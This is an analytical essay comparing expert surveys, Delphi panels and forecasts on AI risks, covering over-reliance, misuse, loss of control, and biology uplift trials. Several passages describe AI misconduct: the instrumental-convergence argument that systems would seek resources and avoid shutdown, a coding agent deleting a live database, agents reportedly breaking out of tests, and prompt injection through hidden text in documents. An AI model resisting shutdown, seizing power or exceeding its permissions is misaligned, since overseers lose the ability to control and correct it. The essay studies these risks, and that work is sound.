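However, open data can't correct a slanted choice of topics. AI Impacts asks four questions about extinction or a similar outcome, but none of its eleven scenarios is about people trusting faulty AI advice. The series therefore shows a good deal about how researchers see extreme outcomes and almost nothing about how they see over-reliance. This affects which figures reach the public debate, though it doesn't make the extinction figures wrong.

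### Whether researchers can forecast such things

AI Impacts itself describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable. In 2023, for example, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but not every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In 2024 they were still far apart, at 2042 and 2098.

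The format of the question also affects the answers. People who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while estimates of its chance by fixed years implied 34 years. Between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the combined date moved 13 years closer, after changing by one year in the previous six. Researchers may have learned something important from the new systems, but the jump also means that their earlier forecasts were poor by their own later standards.

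People with a proven forecasting record gave much lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues in which 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while the AI experts among the other participants gave 3%. The question was narrower than the AI Impacts one because it left out futures in which people survive without power, so disagreement explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Nobody yet knows which group is closer to the truth, because skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

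Grace gives two reasons to ask AI researchers anyway. The first is that some people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the surveys show that this is false. This reason is sound even if every forecast in the survey is bad, because it concerns what researchers believe. The second is that governments must act on some guess about the future, even if nobody writes it down. That justifies asking researchers, but it is no reason to prefer their guess to a superforecaster's. AI Impacts treats its numbers as rough estimates that need closer study, and it would be hard to justify treating them as much more than that.

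### What researchers make of the argument for losing control

The survey also included a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will pursue exactly the goal it receives and may ruin everything the goal leaves out. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% considered it more valuable to work on now than other problems, and 30% considered it less valuable.

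Respondents were more sceptical about one step in the argument, that AI systems would take actions to gain power. They judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and this was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. More than 80% thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Many of the researchers whom Gates interviewed had doubted a step similar to the one about gaining power.

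That step relies on instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system designed to cure a disease and another designed to sell shoes would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Either might therefore try to gain resources and avoid a shutdown, although nobody gave it those aims.

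In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked AI experts whether they knew certain concepts from AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the concepts. This finding is in tension with the view of 55% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

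Some researchers may be calm because they don't know the arguments, but the correlation between knowledge and concern could arise in other ways. Researchers who already fear AI are more likely to read about the danger and learn its vocabulary than those who find the idea silly. Friends and workplaces could also explain both, since someone who shares an office with safety researchers will pick up their terms and perhaps their worries. People who worry about AI coined most of these terms, so knowing them is partly a measure of how close a person is to that community. To find out whether knowledge causes concern, a survey team would have to explain the arguments to a random half of its respondents and then compare how concerned the two halves are.

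### What other surveys found

Other surveys of similar researchers have produced different numbers. In a 2019 survey of 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in each AI Impacts round from 2016 to 2023. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents judged only whether this was plausible, so someone who put the chance at 3% could reasonably have answered either way.

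The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts about the benefits and harms of AI. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the general public. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, in which most respondents were optimists who still saw some chance of disaster.

In October 2026, Cybernews asked AI researchers for their greatest concern. Malicious use came first, chosen by 39 of the 103 respondents (37.9%), ahead of structural effects with 29 (28.2%). The term "structural effects" usually covers changes such as lost jobs and concentrated power. A gap of ten people in a sample this small could easily be due to chance, even if the sample were random.

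Nearly two thirds of the same respondents thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI (systems that develop their own more capable successors) would pose a major risk within five years. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so even the low end is a majority. But someone who thinks the risk is small could easily call it "somewhat plausible".

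## Expert panels that compare risks

The AI Impacts surveys show how likely AI researchers think extinction is, but not whether they would rank it above fraud or lost skills on a single scale. In autumn 2025 Alexander Saeri's team at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech asked 272 specialists to make roughly that comparison. The team used a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may revise their own. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about AI disasters, and its figures suggest that the first panel's probabilities may be too high.

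### How the Delphi study worked

The team invited 826 people from its own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other participants, about four in ten, probably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Participants needed either two years of relevant work, for example in a government AI agency or a think tank, or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

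The 24 risks came from a list that MIT researchers compiled by sorting 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. Participants rated the severity of only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the group of raters differed from risk to risk. Lack of transparency had 163 raters, misalignment 125, over-reliance 111 and environmental harm 34.

For each risk, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The scale defined each level for ten areas of harm, including deaths and financial loss:

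| Level | Score | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | 2 | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 3 | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | 4 | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | 5 | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

The other eight areas were infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. A global collapse of democracy, for instance, counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. Six people who tested the survey beforehand thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophe, so the team raised it to $100 billion. The team didn't add a level for losses in between, and one participant asked which level to choose for a loss of that size.

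The team then turned each spread of points into one severity score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. Multiplying each level's score, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, by its share of the points gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a severity score of 2.55.

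This method treats the steps between levels as equal, although the harm grows enormously from one level to the next. A risk that is certain to kill a few dozen people scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of killing more than a million people or doing no harm. The severity score is therefore a poor guide to how many deaths to expect, and it tends to rank risks that will almost certainly do moderate damage above those that might do enormous damage.

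Participants filled in the points twice, once for each scenario. The "business as usual" scenario assumed that organisations and governments would add no further measures against AI risks, and the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumed they would add realistic, cost-effective ones. The team deliberately kept the second description short, so participants may have pictured quite different policies.

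The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the group's answers along with other people's comments and could change their own ratings, which some did. One raised their scores for races between AI developers after reading the comments, because they had come to think that several severe outcomes could begin with companies cutting corners on safety. Another kept their scores for over-reliance because it had already caused harm. About 79% of the panel completed all three rounds.

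### The five highest severity scores

The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual. The last column gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Risk | Severity score | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
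| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The order within this table means very little. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and the intervals overlap heavily.

Two of the five categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a system is able to do, whether a criminal exploits that ability, the system pursues its own goal or something goes wrong. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a virus fits both. The high score for dangerous capabilities is therefore evidence of worry about both misuse and loss of control, but the study can't separate the two.

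MIT Sloan describes competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries to develop AI, as a condition that can intensify other risks, which makes it an odd item on a list of harms. If a company skips safety tests to beat a rival and criminals then use its model for a cyberattack, the damage could count under competitive dynamics or cyberattacks. False information here means errors that AI systems spread by accident, as distinct from deliberate propaganda, which had its own category.

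Participants rated all 24 risks lower with pragmatic mitigations. The estimated probability of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 7% for competitive dynamics. Participants may have thought these risks easier to reduce than others, but high estimates also have more room to fall. The estimate for environmental harm with mitigations was 12%, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks. It came from the 34 people who claimed expertise in the subject, and specialists may well worry more about their own field than others do.

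### Why misalignment is not in the top five

The category closest to a loss of control was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which the study calls misalignment. Its average probability of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations, which implies about 17% under business as usual. False information had a lower probability, 12.8%, but was in the top five by severity, while misalignment was not.

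This can happen only if the people who rated misalignment put more of their remaining points on the lower levels of harm. Their comments suggest they did so because some thought a catastrophe quite likely, while others doubted that AI systems have goals at all. One of those who thought it likely expected that by 2030 AI systems could complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and that a misaligned system could therefore keep up a sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure.

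Another participant considered this doubt irrelevant and mentioned a story about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while carrying out a task. Whether or not the agent "wanted" anything, it did something its users didn't intend, and the same mistake in an aviation authority's records could cause chaos. A different participant expected a growing number of narrow systems with small misalignments, each doing limited economic or social damage, so they gave less weight to both extremes.

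The average of 17% for misalignment combines very different views. The team found the most disagreement about the worst outcomes, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. Showing people one another's reasons doesn't seem to have resolved the disagreement.

### Why over-reliance ranks eighth and twentieth

The team also asked all 272 participants to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Loss of consensus reality means people can no longer agree on basic facts because AI shows each of them a different version. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth on this list but twentieth of 24 by severity.

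The gap may exist partly because different people answered the two questions. Everyone could name over-reliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. The other 161 may have worried about it more than the specialists did, perhaps because they had seen colleagues or their own children depend on chatbots. The team published its data, so this is easy to check. If the 111 specialists chose over-reliance as a top concern as often as everybody else, the difference in raters would explain little of the gap.

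The severity scale probably matters more. None of its ten areas covers lost skills, weaker judgement or fewer friendships. If junior doctors always consulted an AI system and never learned to diagnose patients without it, the harm would be hard to record on the scale until patients died or hospitals lost money, and most of that might happen after 2030. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid fits the scale immediately. The team acknowledges that participants may have found it easier to imagine the higher levels for security risks than for gradual social changes.

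The scale could measure some of the harm from over-reliance. One rater pointed to lawyers who had submitted court cases invented by an AI system, a mistake that could easily cost $10,000 in a single lawsuit. Such losses would raise over-reliance above "negligible", but even added together they would not make it "catastrophic".

Participants also considered factors besides severity when choosing their top concerns. One excluded likely risks that governments or companies would probably bring under control, such as data leaks, and chose over-reliance because it develops unnoticed and becomes hard to reverse. Another wrote that because AI systems are nearly accurate, people gradually stop being suspicious and miss the large errors. These are good reasons for concern, but a severity score for the next five years would largely leave them out.

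Some of the harm from over-reliance was counted under other headings. A participant who rated "lack of capability or robustness" described large service failures caused by over-reliance on poorly tested systems. Another, under "loss of human agency", mentioned suicides linked to dependence on AI companions. If the team had put all of this into one category, over-reliance might have ranked higher, though how much higher is unknown.

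The twentieth-place ranking therefore shows that specialists expected over-reliance to cause less measurable damage by 2030 than most other risks, but not that they thought it unimportant. The same panel judged health care highly vulnerable to over-reliance because medical errors hurt people directly.

### What the forecasting panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its regular survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

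Experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

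This order differs somewhat from the Delphi ranking. Cyberattacks are near the top of both, but the Delphi team put them in one category with weapons, while the forecasters considered deliberate weaponisation less likely to cause the event. The forecasters also put accidents in infrastructure near the top. Many of these would involve over-reliance. They are not malicious misuse, and they do not necessarily involve a loss of control. If the operators of a water plant trust an AI system's wrong readings without checking them, their trust helps to cause the disaster. Over-reliance can therefore cause sudden, countable harm as well as a slow loss of skill.

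The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
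|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

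### Why the two panels' numbers differ

The two panels considered different events, but their answers can be roughly compared. If there is a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event would come by 2031, the chance of one by 2031 is roughly 15% (62% × 25%). The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%.

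The two probabilities seem to be in the wrong order, since the forecasters' should be higher. Their major harm event requires only 50 deaths, while the Delphi catastrophe requires more than a million, and the financial threshold is $100 billion in both. Any single AI disaster with enough deaths or financial damage to count as a Delphi catastrophe would therefore also count as a major harm event. The forecasters also considered every way AI might cause such an event and allowed slightly more time for it to happen.

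Multiplying medians gives an approximate result. Imagine three forecasters who give a 20%, 60% and 90% chance of an event by 2050. If it does happen by then, they give a 50%, 25% and 10% chance, respectively, that it happens by 2031. The medians, 60% and 25%, multiply to 15%. But the forecasters' own chances for 2031 are 10%, 15% and 9%, with a median of 10%. The error disappears if the forecasters who are surest of the event also expect it soonest, which seems plausible here. Even if they don't, the error would have to be large to explain why the forecasters' figure isn't far above the Delphi one.

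Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. The Delphi figures are means, which a minority of very worried participants can raise considerably, as happened in the AI Impacts surveys. The Delphi medians might be well below 21.5%.

The Delphi scale also covers harms other than deaths and financial losses, the only ones the forecasting question counts. A participant could put points on "catastrophic" solely because they expected AI to help dictators seize power permanently or to destroy privacy worldwide.

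Money may have been easier to count in the Delphi study too, because MIT FutureTech asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". While the forecasters had to imagine one event, participants could reasonably add up many small losses over five years, and some clearly did. One argued that AI-assisted scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion divided by five. Another noted that if a million software engineers each earning $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

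Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert on the forecasting panel expected annual losses to reach $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Cumulative losses would then pass $100 billion well before 2030. A Delphi participant who blamed AI for most of that crime would consider a catastrophe almost certain, even if no single attack came near the threshold.

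Much of this crime would happen without AI, however. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the Delphi results on a discussion forum, where the commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they changed little, he suggested, AI might simply have become associated with existing dangers. One participant's reasoning gives this suspicion some support. When rating the loss of consensus reality, they cited the cost of the war in Ukraine and of trade wars, but AI can hardly be the main cause of either.

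The Forecasting Research Institute handled this problem better by asking about catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of any catastrophe by 2100 and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. But some forecasters attributed a large share to AI because they expected it to be involved in almost every disaster, so the figures still partly depend on what people count as an AI catastrophe.

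### Whether specialists or forecasters are better calibrated

People are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Superforecasters have shown this on questions about politics and world affairs. The Delphi participants have no such record, so the team concedes that the participants' probabilities may be less accurate. The team chose specialists because few general forecasters know enough to distinguish misalignment from, say, the risks of many AI systems interacting.

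People who study a danger may overestimate it, because those who already worry about it are more likely to enter the field and to volunteer for surveys about it, and because their work keeps them thinking about how things could go wrong. In the 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts considered extinction far more likely than superforecasters did, which fits this pattern.

In the 2026 forecasts, however, the superforecasters thought a major harm event was more likely than the experts did (70% against 62%). Their scepticism seems to concern the most extreme outcomes, and an event with 50 deaths is a much more ordinary disaster. It would therefore be wrong to correct the Delphi figures by cutting them all by the same proportion.

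The Delphi team argues that its figures agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", meaning a factor of ten. This is weak reassurance, because an estimate of 20% would meet that standard even if the true chance were 2%, and a government would respond very differently to those two figures.

Events will provide a better test of these estimates. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further measures, and each of the others more than 5%. These probabilities add up to an expected total of at least two categories reaching the catastrophic level. The team warns that it did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably linked. Links between risks don't change the expected total, but they make it likelier that several catastrophes happen together or that none happens,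 and one large disaster could count in several categories. If none happens by the end of 2030, the panel will look too pessimistic, though one such period wouldn't prove that it was.

For now, the rankings deserve somewhat more trust than the percentages. If all specialists exaggerated to the same degree, the order of the risks would still be right. But a different group rated each risk, and some fields may attract more worried people than others. The most reliable result is probably that cyberattacks are among the most likely ways for AI to cause great harm in the near future, because both panels reached it by different methods.

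## What security staff, officials and AI-company employees put first

Academic surveys include few of the people who guard company networks, plan military operations or build the most capable models. These people deal with different failures at work. For example, if an employee pastes a client's contract into a chatbot, a researcher may read about it, but the firm's security team has to find out where the contract went.

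Confidence that AI risk is under control also varies with seniority. Heimdal, a security company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States. According to its press release on TechRound, 29% of American executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. In Britain, the figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal profits from alarm about AI, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference between two groups answering the same survey.

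### Security staff

In September 2026 O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and courses, surveyed 209 security professionals. According to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, 49% named data leaks through commercial AI tools as a main concern, and 49% named staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only about a quarter named AI-generated phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), a gap of 24 points that chance alone would not produce in a sample of this size. Yet 55% had encountered such phishing in the past year, more than any other AI-assisted attack.

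The two leading worries are about colleagues rather than attackers. One is that they trust output without checking it, which is over-reliance. The other is that they paste confidential data into chatbots, which is closest to inappropriate use. The academics in the UCL survey seldom mentioned either, but they were asked to name only one worry.

Mike Loukides, O'Reilly's vice-president of content strategy, suspects the figure for phishing is low because people are familiar with it. Employees regularly get training on it, and filters catch many of the messages before anyone reads them.

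Familiarity alone is a poor explanation for why phishing worries people less than data leaks do, because leaks are familiar too. Check Point, another security company, asked 1,042 security and IT professionals about incidents at work. Attacks that used AI-generated content were reported by 37%, and leaks to or through AI services by 32% (IT Brew, *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*). A survey by the security firm BlackFog put leaks higher, with 47% of security leaders reporting exposure of sensitive data (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*).

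The training and filters probably matter more. Security teams have spent years building defences against phishing, but a contract pasted into a chatbot looks much like ordinary work, so they may not notice the leak. In the Check Point survey, 24% could not say whether they had had an AI incident because they lacked the means to detect one. Clear rules seem to help. In O'Reilly's survey, 17% of respondents at companies with comprehensive AI policies described the use of unapproved tools as widespread, compared with 35% at companies with basic policies. But companies with thorough policies may also be more careful in other ways.

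People can also be less concerned about a threat because they have seen too little of it. Only 11% worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to trick an AI system that reads it. Loukides thinks that figure is too low and cites a study that found such hidden text in about 1% of résumés.

Larger surveys give a similar order. BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks* reports a survey of more than 1,500 professionals by the security company Darktrace, in which 61% named data exposure as a risk and 51% named the misuse or abuse of AI tools. Darktrace launched a product for monitoring companies' AI use on the same day, so it had a reason to emphasise dangers inside companies. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, the consultant Lenny Zeltser describes a survey of over 300 professionals,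 who worried most about the data that flows through AI agents and the credentials those agents use.

O'Reilly's respondents had a related worry, that agents hold too many permissions or have no clear owner. This is a concern about control, but on the scale of an employee with too much access. None of these surveys can show what security staff think about superhuman AI. Loukides regards the fear of extinction as a distraction from present harm, and O'Reilly's questions reflect that focus on the present.

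### National-security officials

The Institute for Security and Technology invited 350 people to its survey, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute found invitees through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The institute acknowledges that people who already see AI as an important policy issue are probably overrepresented.

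The leading worry changed with the subject:

| Subject of the question | Respondents | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats from AI to US national security | All | Misuse by adversaries (72%) | Automated disinformation (51%) |
| Military use of AI | All | Decisions too fast for human command (62%) | Lethal systems that act without human approval |
| AI-enabled cyber capabilities | 42 who chose the cyber section | Finding and exploiting software flaws (52%) | Social engineering, such as phishing (35%) |
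| AI in nuclear command | 42 who chose the nuclear section | False or ambiguous warnings (62%) | Automation bias under time pressure (62%) |

The first two rows give the share who ranked a threat in their top three, while the cyber row gives the share who called a capability a critical risk. The 52% represents about 22 people, and the lead over social engineering is about seven people. The broader finding has stronger support, since 90% rated exploit discovery a critical or high risk. In their comments, the cyber specialists mostly expected AI to find existing weaknesses faster, especially at small water and power operators, rather than invent wholly new attacks.

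In the nuclear section, over-reliance was among the most serious dangers. An officer with a few minutes to judge an alert may accept a false warning because the system has been right so often. Respondents feared an accidental war more than a deliberate attack.

On the general list, 39% of respondents ranked "humans gradually ceding agency" to AI systems among their top three threats, a threat that involves both over-reliance and loss of control. One respondent worried about not knowing which safeguards AI had removed and which human skills had declined.

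Although fewer people ranked this threat highly than misuse, they thought a loss of control quite likely. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. (The Institute for Security and Technology misstates this in its web summary, where 33% becomes the share of people who expected it to happen.) Yet a majority put the chance of extinction from AI within fifty years below 1%. Many must have imagined a loss of control that people would survive, such as a rogue program loose on the internet. (The AI Impacts median of 10% also counts permanent loss of power.)

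### Software developers

Software developers deal with AI's mistakes in detail, because faulty code usually fails eventually. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 30,903 developers between June and August 2026. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* reports that nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, and only 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions.

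In the 2025 round, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). The newer figures don't show that trust has recovered. A developer who distrusts AI output in general can still trust a piece of code after testing it.

Tech.co's *Survey* reports that the 2025 questionnaire also asked, "When using AI tools, which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" and that 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". The question measures what developers have experienced, which isn't necessarily what they fear most. But almost-right answers can also lull people into over-reliance, as one Delphi participant warned.

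The evidence on lost skills is less clear. IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* reports that 59% of developers in the 2026 survey intentionally avoid AI at work or school, and lists the loss of job skills among the top reasons, at 17%. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* gives 17% as the share concerned that AI may replace them. Both outlets may be paraphrasing the same survey answer, in which case it is unclear how many developers fear losing their skills and how many fear losing their jobs.

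Most of the 59% who "avoid" AI must do so only for certain tasks, since TechRadar reports that only 17.2% of developers don't use AI tools. Whatever their reasons, doing some work without AI is a sensible way to preserve a skill.

Developers who use AI more often also trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users may have learned which tasks AI does well, or they may have stopped noticing its errors. People who trusted AI from the start may also use it more often. Stack Overflow has a stake in the subject because programmers can now ask a chatbot the questions they used to post on its site.

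### People at frontier AI companies

More than 1,000 researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in summer 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. They warn of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

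So many signatures show that fear of losing control extends beyond a few eccentrics and outside campaigners. Like the letters of 2023, though, this one can't show how common the fear is. If the companies had 20,000 technical employees between them, 1,000 signatures would be 5%, but the other 95% would include people who disagreed, never saw the letter or worried about their jobs. Friends and colleagues also recruit one another, so a letter can spread quickly through one team and hardly reach the next.

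Signing a letter also doesn't show which risk a person ranks first. Someone who thinks terrorists with AI are the greatest danger could sign a letter about control because they support the policy it asks for. The letter also came out around the time companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests, which may have persuaded some people to sign.

Axios reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter warning about the misuse of AI to develop biological weapons and calling for more safeguards. Almost all AI leaders also cite the threat of an engineered pathogen in private conversations with Axios reporters, according to the publication.

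Axios reporters asked leaders "What AI risk worries you most?", which is nearly the same question as the one in the UCL survey. The leaders nearly agreed, which is striking because researchers' answers in that survey varied widely. But Axios doesn't say how many people it asked or how it chose them, and these leaders meet one another, so they may have settled on a common answer.

They may have better information, since their companies test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. But the answer is also convenient for them, because a company can promise guardrails against terrorists, while a leader who named loss of control would be admitting that the product itself might be dangerous. Fear of pathogens also supports the case for keeping models closed, since outsiders can strip the guardrails from openly released ones. The fear may still be sincere, and national-security specialists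 share it to some degree. Of those who answered the institute's questions on biology, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI makes dangerous dual-use research harder to manage.

### Whether people fear the failures they handle

Each group seems most concerned about the failure it would have to deal with. Security teams clean up after leaks, officials plan against hostile states, and developers repair code that almost works. Engineers at an AI company would have to stop a model that got out of control.

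Phishing doesn't fit, because security staff deal with it more than with any other AI-assisted attack but rank it low. Few of O'Reilly's respondents chose prompt injection, which should be a leading worry even under the narrower claim that people fear the failures they are responsible for and have no good defence against.

Company leaders also don't fit the idea that people put first the risks they would have to deal with in their own work. Hospitals and health agencies would have to handle an outbreak, while AI companies are responsible only for refusing to help cause one. Academic researchers fit the idea even less well, because they named malicious use more often than anything else, although very few of them will ever investigate a fraud or defend a network.

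The officials' answers raise a different difficulty, because officials put adversaries first on national security in general but most feared their own side's false warnings and misplaced trust on nuclear command. Saying that officials must handle both risks would make almost any answer fit the pattern. The subject of the question is a simpler explanation, though only 42 people answered the nuclear section and they may differ from the rest. It is also a simpler explanation for the other groups' answers. Stack Overflow, for example, asked programmers about their tools, so they were unlikely to rank a pathogen first.

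People's jobs probably influence what they fear, but these surveys can't separate that influence from the effect of how the questions were worded. The Institute for Security and Technology could begin to do so with the answers it already has, because all 111 respondents ranked the same list of threats to national security. If the cyber specialists ranked vulnerabilities in AI systems much higher than the diplomats did, the question's wording could not explain the difference.

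## Experiments on deliberate misuse

People who rank misuse first assume that AI lets someone do harm they couldn't do, or couldn't do as well, without it. Experiments can test parts of this assumption, which surveys can't, and since 2025 researchers have run large ones in biology, cybersecurity and persuasion. Each experiment measures only one danger, so none is enough by itself to rank misuse above over-reliance or loss of control.

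### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use AI. The other group can usually still use the internet, because people who want to cause harm already have it. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so researchers use a harmless task that needs similar skills.

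It is quicker and cheaper to test the model alone, but the results can be very different. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, recounts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on a similar test, in which leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models 55% to 61%. Novices who used AI scored 28%. They beat the experts, but they would have done much better by handing in a good model's answers unchanged. (Part of the gap may exist because the novices had older models.)

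A model's score measures how much help is available, and uplift measures how much of that help people manage to use. The difference matters less when a model can carry out the whole task without a skilled person, as models increasingly can in cyberattacks.

### Biology

The largest trial of hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks,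 and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%).

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The gap of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse, and it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

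The interval is so wide because very few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

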